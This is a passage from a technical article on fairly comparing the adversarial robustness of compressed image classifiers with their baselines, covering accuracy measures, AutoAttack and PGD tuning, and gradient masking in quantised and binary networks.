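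In this example, the ratio equals the robust accuracy among inputs first classified correctly, as it always does when both accuracies come from the same images and an initial error counts as a failure. The two can differ if a researcher measures clean accuracy on 10,000 images but attacks only 1,000 of them. The attack success rate gives the same information, because *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of inputs first classified correctly. In the example, this rate is 50 per cent for the baseline and 45 per cent for the compressed model. Some comparisons of compressed models for computer code also use the ratio.

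The raw accuracies are enough to decide which of these two networks to use. The baseline is more accurate both on clean images and under attack, so it gives more correct answers whatever share of the inputs an attacker alters.

Often neither network has both the higher clean accuracy and the higher robust accuracy. Wang (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, 2026) gave published adversarially trained networks a new final layer that picks a class by its distance from the image's features. In one CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 85.3 to 82.8 per cent and robust accuracy rose from 58.0 to 63.6 per cent. Taking those figures at face value, the new version gives more correct answers only if attackers alter more than about 31 per cent of the inputs. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold drops to about 4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues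 likewise argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are unlikely and errors under attack do little harm.

### Why the fall and the ratio favour inaccurate networks

A classifier can have the best possible fall in accuracy and the best possible ratio of attacked to clean accuracy and still be useless. If it labels every image "cat" in a test set with ten equally common classes, it scores 10 per cent both on clean images and under any attack, so its fall is zero and its ratio is 100 per cent.

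Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, split the error under attack into two parts. In terms of accuracies, the split is

$$1-r = (1-a) + (a-r).$$

The term $1-a$ is the ordinary error, and $a-r$ is the fall. For true robust accuracy, the fall equals the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. A constant classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero. Judging a network only by its fall ignores its ordinary error.

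Robust accuracy on all inputs includes both terms, but it can favour a constant classifier too. In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line and the correct label alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent on clean points and 0 under attack, because every point is within $\epsilon$ of a strip with the other label. A constant classifier scores 50 per cent on both. Real images are rarely this extreme, but the example is a good reason to always report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy.

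Real networks also rank differently depending on the measure. Zhang and colleagues list two earlier CIFAR-10 defences under the same 20-step PGD attack. The first has 27.07 per cent clean accuracy and 23.54 per cent robust accuracy, and the second has 87.30 and 47.04 per cent. The first has a much higher ratio of robust to clean accuracy, at 87 per cent against 54, but the second is right about twice as often under attack and more than three times as often without one.

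The fall is particularly misleading for compressed models, because heavy compression leaves less accuracy to lose. Gui and colleagues noticed that the gap between clean and robust accuracy was smaller for their compressed networks than for the uncompressed originals. They suggested, cautiously, that compression done well might have a beneficial regularising effect. Figures from their own appendix, for the 32-bit version of ATMC on CIFAR-10, point to a simpler explanation:

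| Weights kept | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 75.69 | 48.75 | 26.9 | 64.4 |
| 0.3% | 72.19 | 46.45 | 25.7 | 64.3 |
| 0.1% | 56.78 | 36.08 | 20.7 | 63.5 |

Robust accuracy drops by almost 13 points from the top row to the bottom, although the fall from clean to robust accuracy shrinks by 6 points, which could be mistaken for an improvement. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy hardly changes, so the network loses both in roughly the same proportion. We would expect a less accurate network to show a smaller fall even without any regularising effect.

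None of the five measures corrects the overestimate of robust accuracy that results when an attack misses some failures, and the ratio of robust to clean accuracy enlarges it. If a network has 80 per cent clean accuracy and its robust accuracy is overestimated by 1 percentage point, the ratio is 1.25 percentage points too high.

### Easy inputs and the jointly correct set

Another problem with the ratio is that it scores each network on a different set of images, since it counts only those the network classifies correctly without an attack. In the example, the compressed model misclassifies 120 clean images that the baseline gets right. Those images tend to be difficult ones, near a decision boundary, and the baseline classifies only 10 of them correctly under attack. Excluding them from the baseline's score would raise its survival rate from 50 per cent (450 of 900) to 56.4 per cent (440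 of 780) without any change to the network. The compressed model's 5-point lead by the ratio comes entirely from this selection effect.

It can still be sensible to restrict an analysis to inputs that the network classifies correctly before the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) follows attacks step by step and leaves out images that the network already gets wrong, because they could distort the statistics. But clean accuracy across its retrained networks ranged from 84 to 92 per cent, so the averages for two of these networks can cover noticeably different sets of images.

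Comparing survival only on images that both networks classified correctly before the attack removes this difference, since both are tested on the same images. It can also reveal a real gain. Suppose the 120 images were no harder than the rest, and the baseline still classified 60 of them correctly under attack. It would then keep 390 of the 780 shared images, or 50 per cent, against the compressed model's 56.2. All four accuracies would be the same as before, but the compressed model would now be harder to fool on the shared images. The totals and the size of the shared set are only enough to place the baseline's survival rate on that set between 42 and 58 per cent.

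The jointly correct set leaves out 220 of the 1,000 images, including all 120 that the baseline gets right and the compressed model does not. If compression ruins a network's performance on one kind of image, this measure does not capture the damage. The shared images are also easier than average, so neither survival rate should be quoted as the network's robustness. The set also depends on which two networks are compared, so a baseline compared with three compressed models has three different survival rates, unless the researcher uses only the images that all four get right. Very heavy compression may leave little to compare, as with over-pruned EEG (brain-wave) networks whose clean accuracy is near chance.

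### Three ways to match clean accuracy

The choice of measure matters much less when the two networks have the same clean accuracy, because robust accuracy, the drop from clean to robust accuracy, and the ratio of robust to clean accuracy then all rank them in the same order. Researchers can match clean accuracy, but each way of doing so changes something else.

The simplest way to keep clean accuracy similar is to compress less. A researcher sets a tolerance, say 1 point of clean accuracy, and uses the highest sparsity or lowest bit width that stays within it on a validation set. This leaves the baseline unchanged, but the result applies only to mild compression, and heavier compression may harm robustness even if mild compression doesn't. Bit width also changes in coarse steps, so if 8 bits are within the tolerance and 4 bits are far outside it, the comparison covers only 8 bits.

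Another way to match clean accuracy is to weaken the baseline, by stopping its training early or using a smaller network. Rice and colleagues found that robustness declines late in adversarial training, so an earlier checkpoint may be less accurate on clean images but more robust. Using a smaller baseline changes the question to whether to prune a large network or train a small one. Both methods compare the compressed model with a network that nobody would otherwise use. This can help explain a difference in robustness, but it doesn't show whether the compressed model is a safe replacement for the original baseline.

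The most informative way is to compare whole curves of clean against robust accuracy. TRADES makes this possible because its training objective has an explicit weight on robustness. In the notation used above for adversarial training, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + w \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

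where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of output probabilities and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. A larger $w$ puts more emphasis on keeping the output stable and less on getting clean images right. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of $w$, with a budget of about 8/255. Five of them are:

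| Weight $w$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

A hypothetical pruned network has 85.2 per cent clean accuracy and 47 per cent robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 20 points higher than that of the dense network at $w=0.1$, but 1.2 points lower than that of the dense network at $w=2$, which has the same clean accuracy. The dense network could therefore make the same 20-point gain without pruning, through a change to the training setting $w$ alone.

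These figures also show that clean accuracy must be matched within a tight tolerance. Each point of clean accuracy trades for about 2 points of robust accuracy between $w=1$ and $w=2$, and for more than 6 between $w=0.1$ and $w=0.2$. Two networks matched to within 1 point of clean accuracy could therefore differ by several points of robust accuracy just because they balance the two slightly differently.

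The same doubt applies to Wang's network, which gained 5.6 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy. On Zhang and colleagues' curve, lowering clean accuracy from 85.22 to 82.90 per cent raised robust accuracy by only 2 points, which suggests that Wang's new layer did more than trade one for the other. But that curve comes from a different network under a different attack, so a proper test would require retraining Wang's starting network at several weights. The doubt does not apply to the same pair of methods on CIFAR-100, because clean accuracy stayed at 65.9 per cent while robust accuracy rose from 31.5 to 33.3 per cent.

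If one method's curve lies above another's over a range of clean accuracies, that method is more robust at every clean accuracy in the range. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (2019) compares network designs this way, using the Pareto frontier, the set of results where neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) plots the curves for TRADES and for DBAT, a method that treats adversarial examples as separate classes. TRADES could not reach DBAT's clean accuracy at any weight without losing nearly all its robustness, which a comparison at one weight each could not have established.

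Many papers use only one weight. *SORA* (2026), for instance, runs TRADES at $w=6$ in all its experiments, following the recommendation for CIFAR-10. But the best weight can depend on the size of the network. The original search used larger networks, so *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repeated it on a ten-layer ResNet and found that robust accuracy was highest at $w=9$. Giving a large network and its compressed version the same weight may therefore favour one of them.

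Drawing curves takes a lot of compute, since five weights, two methods and three random seeds require 30 training runs. The curves also compare training methods rather than two finished networks.

### Effective robustness

Researchers who study natural distribution shift, such as new photographs collected in a different way, also have to compare models whose clean accuracy differs, and they have a well-developed method for doing so. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent on the new photographs and another whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76. The second model is more accurate on the new photographs, as one would expect because it started 10 points higher.

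To make this expectation precise, they tested 78 ordinary ImageNet models on the original test set and on shifted ones. On ImageNetV2, a replication of the test set with new images, accuracy on the original images predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. They fitted a trend, $\beta(x)$, which gives the expected shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with clean accuracy $x$. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that trend:

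$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

The trend is a straight line after a logit transformation, which replaces each accuracy $x$ with $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The ratio is a cruder version of the same correction, accurate only if shifted accuracy is proportional to clean accuracy. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) uses the ratio as this correction and finds that it is roughly constant on corrupted copies of ImageNet images but lower for adversarially trained models on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes.

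Taori and colleagues warn that effective robustness is not enough, because a change to a model can raise it while lowering both clean and shifted accuracy. They therefore add relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between the changed model and its original. On a test that uses the worst frame in a short stretch of video, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 4.3 points above the trend but 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

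This correction does not carry over directly to adversarial inputs. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that robustness to small pixel changes follows no such trend, because ordinarily trained models have little or no such robustness at any clean accuracy. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, the ordinarily trained network got 0 of 10,000 images right under attack. If the expected robust accuracy is always about zero, effective robustness is just robust accuracy.

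One could fit a trend to adversarially trained networks instead, but even its direction would depend on which networks were used. Networks with lower clean accuracy are more robust along the TRADES curve but less robust in Gui and colleagues' series of increasingly sparse networks. A compressed model with low clean accuracy could therefore be below the first trend and above the second. Attack slack is another problem, because a network on which the attack works badly will appear to be above the trend. Tests on new photographs don't have this problem because they involve no attack.

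Effective robustness on new photographs also cannot replace a test under attack. Across the non-standard models in Taori and colleagues' collection, effective robustness had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which tested 55 ImageNet models, even reports a trade-off between natural and adversarial robustness within the same architecture.

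Researchers can still compare a model's robustness with the robustness expected at its clean accuracy, provided they say where the expectation comes from. For a compressed model, the dense network's own curve is a good choice. The hypothetical pruned network above is 1.2 points below that curve.

### What to report

Any comparison should give clean and measured robust accuracy for both networks on the same inputs. Bunzel keeps the loss of clean accuracy separate from robust accuracy, arguing that the trade-off has two dimensions. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* also uses a combined score, F1-robust, which is convenient for ranking but fixes the relative weight of ordinary errors and errors under attack, even though the appropriate weight would differ between a hospital and a photo app.

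The nine counts in the joint outcome table should go alongside these accuracies. They take up little space, and readers can use them to calculate all five measures and run a paired test of the difference in robust accuracy.

The researcher should also choose the main measure before running the attack, based on the question being asked. If the question is whether to replace a model in use, the main measure should be robust accuracy on all inputs, reported alongside clean accuracy. A claim that compression makes correct answers harder to overturn calls for survival on the jointly correct set, and a claim about a training method calls for the curves. In the invented example, a researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could report a loss of 1 point, a tie, or a gain of 5 or 9 points, all arithmetically correct.

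## Giving each model an equally strong attack

Attacking two networks with the same settings can rank them in the wrong order. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and about 90 per cent clean accuracy. One was trained with extra unlabelled images, the other with adversarial interpolation. A 100-step gradient attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 left them with 61.74 and 71.40 per cent accuracy, respectively. Adding three more attacks lowered these figures to 59.53 and 36.45 per cent.

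Every adversarial example is a real failure, so the first attack had at least 2 points of slack on one network and at least 35 on the other. A stronger attack puts a lower bound on a weaker attack's slack, but nobody can observe the stronger attack's own slack. The aim is to make that remaining slack small and about equal on both networks by attacking both as hard as possible and checking whether further effort still changes the result.

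### PGD step by step

PGD starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection $P$ moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

If the gradient keeps the same sign, an attack with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 moves a pixel's brightness from 100 (out of 255) to 102, 104, 106 and then 108. The pixel then stays at 108 because the projection undoes each further step. With a step size of 0.5, ten steps raise it only to 105, so the attack doesn't use the whole budget. With a step size of 16, every update puts the pixel at 92 or 108, so the attack never tests the values in between.

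The best step size depends on the network. Croce and Hein tried steps of a tenth, a quarter and twice the budget on 43 networks, with and without momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. A quarter of the budget with momentum was best on average, but the best combination varied. Steps of twice the budget were much worse on most networks but best on a few. Croce and Hein think that those few had gradients unsuited to normal PGD, and that very large steps therefore worked as a kind of random search. If compression moves a network into this group, a step size that suits the baseline will be a poor choice for the compressed network.

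More iterations don't necessarily make up for a bad step size. In runs of 1,000 iterations, the loss levelled off early for almost every step size, below the value that a better method reached. Restarts, which repeat the attack from new random points and keep any successful result, help when the search gets stuck in different places.

The choice of loss can matter even more. PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If $p_y$ is almost exactly 1, the gradient vanishes, as it did in defensive distillation. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which uses the network's raw scores $z$, or logits:

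$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two labels score 8 and 4, DLR is $-2/6$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged, but raises $p_y$ from 0.88 to a number that ordinary computer arithmetic can't tell from 1. Binary networks often have such large scores. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30 per cent clean accuracy, a cross-entropy attack left 79.67 per cent and a DLR attack 41.16.

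### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks whose settings are fixed in advance. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget and may halve them at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at that checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. This schedule lets APGD search the whole allowed region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

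The first version maximises cross-entropy. The second uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims for a particular wrong label, and runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. The accuracy of the network trained by adversarial interpolation was 49.40 per cent under untargeted DLR and 37.54 per cent under the targeted form.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and it succeeds if that change is within the budget. It also uses gradients, and on some networks it beats both forms of APGD. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image, without using gradients, and keeps those that help the attack. It can query the network up to 5,000 times.

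Square Attack was essential against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output discontinuous. The two versions of APGD left this network with 39.99 and 32.34 per cent accuracy. FAB left it with 79.28 per cent, the same as its clean accuracy, so FAB had found no adversarial examples. Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.44 per cent.

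AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail. If $S_A(f,x_i)$ is 1 when network $f$ still classifies input $x_i$ correctly after attack $A$, and 0 otherwise, then

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_A S_A(f,x_i).$$

Taking the minimum across attacks for each image is right because one successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, even if the others missed it. The resulting accuracy can be lower than under any single attack. One network's accuracy was 69.62, 29.73, 29.10 and 66.77 per cent under the four attacks separately, but it classified only 26.93 per cent of images correctly under all four, because different attacks fooled it on different images.

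AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. PGD still considerably overestimates the robustness of some recent networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one network had 51.31 per cent accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack.

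Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and their results show why further testing should follow it. The k-winners-take-all network kept 18.50 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, but a longer Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, reduced accuracy to 8.0 per cent on a sample of 500 images. Because AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, it can still overestimate robust accuracy by different amounts for a baseline and a compressed model.

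Networks with random components need a different version of AutoAttack. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a network with random starting states using AutoAttack-rand, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. They reported 76.63 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and warned that published figures from standard AutoAttack give context but are not a matched comparison.

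### Robustness curves

AutoAttack at 8/255 is often too strong to separate compressed models from their baselines, because most of these models have had no adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it reduced nearly all such networks to below 10 per cent accuracy, and used FGSM and PGD for its main results instead. These weaker attacks produce larger differences in accuracy between networks, but some of the differences may arise only because the attacks miss more failures. It is better to keep AutoAttack and lower the perturbation budget. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) ran AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

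A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, but many papers report only one point on it. For instance, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) takes all its robust accuracies from AutoAttack at 8/255. The choice of point can greatly change the size of an effect. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026), a study of defences against the reconstruction of training images, each point of reduction in leakage went with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the perturbation. A pruned network's curve can also cross its baseline's, so neither network is more robust at every budget.

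A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve in one run, because it searches for the smallest change to each image that fools the network. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) alternates between moving the perturbation along the gradient, much as PGD does, and adjusting the limit on the perturbation's size. If the altered image fools the network, FMN lowers the limit by up to 5 per cent. Otherwise, it raises the limit by the same proportion. These adjustments shrink during the run.

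Let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest harmful perturbation found for image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if the network misclassifies the unaltered image. Measured robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d_i > \epsilon$. If four images have distances of 0, 3/255, 6/255 and 11/255, robust accuracy is 75 per cent at a budget of 2/255, 50 per cent at 4/255 and 25 per cent at 8/255. A poor search makes the distances too large, so a curve of robust accuracy against budget can also overstate robustness.

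### Tuning the attack to the network

Mura, Floris and colleagues (*HO-FMN*, 2024) made FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, then tuned the attack for each network. They tried 12 combinations, running 32 trials of each with different settings. Eight trials used settings spread evenly over the allowed ranges, and the other 24 used settings chosen using a statistical model of the earlier results. The best settings were those that gave the smallest median perturbation. They then ran the three best combinations on 1,000 new images.

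For their nine networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, the attack's best initial step size ranged from 0.031 to 0.299 with the same loss, optimiser and schedule. Some of this tenfold spread may arise because the attack is not very sensitive to step size. The lowest value was at the bottom of the search range, so a smaller step might have worked better.

At a budget of 8/255, the best tuned attack gave accuracies 2.1 to 3.9 points below those of FMN with its default settings. The order of the nine networks stayed the same, which is some comfort for users of default attacks, but the differences between networks changed. Here are the results for a WideResNet and the smaller ResNet-18, which had different training:

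| Attack | WideResNet (%) | ResNet-18 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 65.1 | 61.0 | 4.1 |
| APGD, DLR | 61.6 | 61.6 | 0.0 |
| FMN, default | 63.9 | 63.5 | 0.4 |
| FMN, best tuned | 61.8 | 59.6 | 2.2 |

A researcher could report a tie or a clear lead for the larger network, depending on the attack. Comparing the lowest figure in each column gives the larger network a lead of 2.0 points. That is the best estimate available from the four attacks combined, but 1,000 images are too few to be sure of it without a paired test.

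Mura and colleagues chose attack settings that worked well at the median perturbation sizes, about 11/255 to 13/255, but then compared accuracies at 8/255. On one network, the top-ranked settings left 72.4 per cent accuracy, while the third-ranked settings left 71.7. If the comparison concerns one budget, it makes sense to tune the attack for the lowest accuracy at that budget.

### A procedure for two networks

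Carlini and colleagues had already advised researchers in 2019 to check that their attacks had converged. Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow this guidance could end up with poor evaluations, and blamed the need to tune each attack by hand. For a comparison, the tuning itself needs rules:

1. Fix the threat model and the list of budgets before running any attack.
2. Draw up one list of losses, step sizes and schedules. Give each network the same number of trials on the same few hundred images. If the best value for either network is at the edge of its range, widen the range for both.
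3. Take the best settings for each network and keep doubling the iterations, then the restarts, until accuracy stops falling. One network may need many more than the other.
4. Run every attack on both networks, including the settings tuned for the other one. Include at least one attack that uses no gradients.
5. Keep the worst outcome for each input, and compare the networks on those outcomes.

Using the test images to choose the most damaging attack does not create the bias that comes from using them to choose the best model. An adversarial example found by chance still makes the network misclassify, whereas a model that scored well by chance may do worse on new images. Randomised networks are an exception because their output for the same input can change between runs, so a successful attack on them should hold up over repeated runs.

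Suppose a researcher applies this procedure to a baseline and a quantised model, with these invented results on 1,000 images:

| Attack | Baseline (%) | Compressed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default PGD: cross-entropy, 10 steps, one start | 46 | 50 | +4 |
| Best of 12 settings for each network, 10 steps | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| The same settings, 200 steps, five restarts | 44 | 41 | −3 |
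| Worst outcome per input over all attacks | 43 | 39 | −4 |

The default attack already worked well against the baseline, so tuning the attack lowered the baseline's accuracy by only 3 points. The compressed model lost 11 points, most of them after a change of loss and a longer search. It had been 4 points more accurate than the baseline under the default attack, but was 4 points less accurate once the attack was tuned for each model.

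Tuning the attack for only one network biases the comparison against that network. Tuning only against the compressed model gives 46 for the baseline and 39 for the compressed model, a loss of 7 points, where the best estimate is a loss of 4. Tuning only against the baseline gives 43 for the baseline and 50 for the compressed model, an apparent gain of 7 points, which is further from the best estimate than the 4-point gain without any tuning.

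### Equal settings, compute, effort or convergence

Using the same attack settings for both networks takes little effort and is easy to reproduce, but it is fair only if both networks respond to those settings in the same way. In the invented example, equal settings made the compressed model appear more robust than its baseline when it was not.

Equal compute is a reasonable basis for comparing attacks. *AttackBench* (2024), which tested 102 attack techniques, limits every attack to the same number of queries and scores it by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks combined. When comparing networks, however, the same rule gives a weaker attack to the network that takes more compute to attack. If a randomised network needs 20 gradients for each step and its baseline needs one, an equal number of gradients gives the attack on the randomised network a twentieth as many steps.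 Equal running time gives the attack more steps on a compressed model that runs faster. A query limit is still appropriate when the threat model includes one, such as when an attacker must pay for every query to an online service.

Spending equal effort tuning the attack on the compressed network and its baseline prevents the bias that comes from tuning it on only one. But the same number of trials, such as 32, may be plenty for one network and too few for the other.

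Running attacks until they converge comes closest to the aim of a small slack on both networks. But a flat curve of accuracy against iterations shows only that this attack has stopped improving. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD's loss levelled off while APGD went on to find higher values. Convergence is therefore convincing only when several different kinds of attack have all levelled off. The most defensible rule is to give both networks at least the same tuning effort, then continue on each until its results converge, even if one takes ten times as much computation. The paper should report the computation used for each network.

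### Cost and shortcuts

Full AutoAttack can take 1,900 gradient-based iterations (19 runs of 100) and 5,000 queries per image. Once any attack has fooled the network on an image, further attacks on that image can't change its worst outcome. Skipping them saves a lot of time without changing the measured robust accuracy, although the researcher no longer gets a separate accuracy for each attack.

HO-FMN, Mura and colleagues' attack, runs quickly but takes a long time to tune. It took about 5 seconds for 128 images, while APGD took 18 to 20 seconds to find minimum perturbations of similar size because it had to search over budgets. Tuning one combination took about 263 seconds, so tuning all 12 would take nearly an hour per network. At these speeds, HO-FMN makes up the time spent tuning one combination after about 2,400 images, but makes up the time for all 12 only after about 28,000, which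 is more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains. The reason to tune is therefore to make the attack stronger.

Other shortcuts weaken the attack. When Wang tested networks with a new distance-based final layer, he used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, cut the iterations from 100 to 40 and left out FAB. He reports accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. He argues that this does not affect his comparisons, because he evaluated every network with the same settings.

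Like any other slack, the shift cancels only if it is the same size on both networks. We can use the leaderboard to find the shift only for the original networks, because it doesn't include the ones Wang changed. The changed networks may well have a different shift, because the new layer makes the output discontinuous and, as Wang says, obscures the gradients. Wang also added attacks on two substitutes for the new layer, which should reduce the slack by an unknown amount.

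His gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. If the original networks' scores are 0.5 points too high, a changed network's score would only have to be 0.9 points too high to produce the smallest gain. To produce the largest, it would have to be 6.1 points too high, which the shorter attack alone is much less likely to cause.

The half-point shift also combines the effects of using fewer images and running fewer iterations. At 70 per cent accuracy, the result on a random quarter of the 10,000 test images can easily differ from the full-set result by 0.8 points. Much of this sampling error cancels when both networks are tested on the same images. The effect of fewer iterations cancels only if the last 60 would have fooled both networks on the same share of images. That is plausible for two networks that differ only in their random seed, but much less so when one has a new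 layer whose output jumps or is rounded.

A researcher can check whether a short attack favors the compressed model by running the full attack on the images each network still classifies correctly after the short one. This takes only moderate compute because the other images already count as errors. If too many images remain, a random sample of a few hundred per network will give an estimate. If accuracy falls by another 0.5 points on the baseline and 3 on the compressed model, the short attack has overstated the compressed model's robustness relative to the baseline by 2.5 points.

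## Attacking quantised networks properly

Running an attack for longer helps little if the gradient that guides it is zero. Quantisation can cause this by rounding the activations or by making the logits very large, and each problem needs its own remedy. Without these remedies, an attack can leave a quantised network with 78 per cent accuracy when a repaired attack would reduce it to almost zero. Most of the evidence comes from binary networks, the extreme case in which each quantised value is either −1 or +1.

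### How quantisation destroys the gradient

*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) describes a network with binary weights and activations as piecewise constant. As a pixel gets brighter, the output stays the same until an activation flips, and then the output jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

Rounding only the weights still leaves a slope with respect to the pixels that the attacker changes. If a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.5, the response to a pixel value $x$ changes from $0.537x$ to $0.5x$. The slope disappears only if the network also rounds the result, $0.5x$.

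Large logits can make the gradient vanish even when the activations are not rounded, as happened with defensive distillation. Binary networks are prone to this problem because their weights of −1 and +1 are much larger in magnitude than the small fractions in an ordinary network, so they produce larger sums. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, found logits about four times as large in a small binary network as in its full-precision counterpart.

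Neither problem affects every quantised network, and some 8-bit networks for EEG recordings showed no masking at all.

### The straight-through estimator

Training a network with rounded activations runs into the same zero slope, and the usual solution works for attacks too. The straight-through estimator keeps the rounding when the network computes its output but ignores it when computing the gradient. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write it as

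$$y = x + \mathrm{stop\_gradient}\big[Q(x) - x\big],$$

where $Q$ is the rounding function and the software treats the bracket as a constant when it differentiates. If $Q$ rounds to the nearest 0.5 and $x$ is 0.37, the bracket is 0.13 and the output is 0.5, as it should be. The derivative is 1 instead of 0.

This is a reasonable substitute when there are many small steps, because a staircase rises at about the same average rate as a straight line. It is cruder for a binary activation, which has only one step. The common version for binary networks uses a slope of 1 for inputs between −1 and 1 and a slope of 0 elsewhere.

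The estimator does not fully eliminate the problem of obfuscated gradients, although Lin and colleagues say it does. Khalil and colleagues varied one input of a small binary network with three hidden layers and compared its outputs with those of the smoothed network that supplies the substitute gradient. The two behaved very differently, so a step that raises the smoothed network's loss may leave the real network's loss unchanged. The estimator also leaves the logits as large as they were.

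### Rescaling the logits

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, address the large logits. They start by splitting the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x \ell = (p-y)\,J.$$

Here $p$ is the list of output probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. Their difference is the error signal. The Jacobian $J$ gives how much each logit changes when each pixel changes. If the error signal or the Jacobian vanishes, the gradient vanishes too.

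The attacker can multiply all the logits by a positive constant $\beta$ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The largest logit stays the largest, so every prediction stays the same, and an adversarial example for the rescaled network also fools the original. The gradient, however, becomes

$$\nabla_x \ell_\beta = \big(p(\beta)-y\big)\,\beta J.$$

Suppose a network gives three labels the logits 200, 80 and 40, and the first label is correct. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the results are:

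| $\beta$ | Probabilities | Error signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.999994, 0.000006, 0.0000001 | −0.000006, 0.000006, 0.0000001 |
| 0.028 | 0.956, 0.033, 0.011 | −0.044, 0.033, 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.365, 0.324, 0.311 | −0.635, 0.324, 0.311 |

Without rescaling, the computer rounds the two small probabilities to exactly zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. At $\beta=0.1$ the gradient is nonzero, but the second label contributes about 55 times as much to it as the third. That ratio falls to three at $\beta=0.028$ and to nearly one at $\beta=0.001$.

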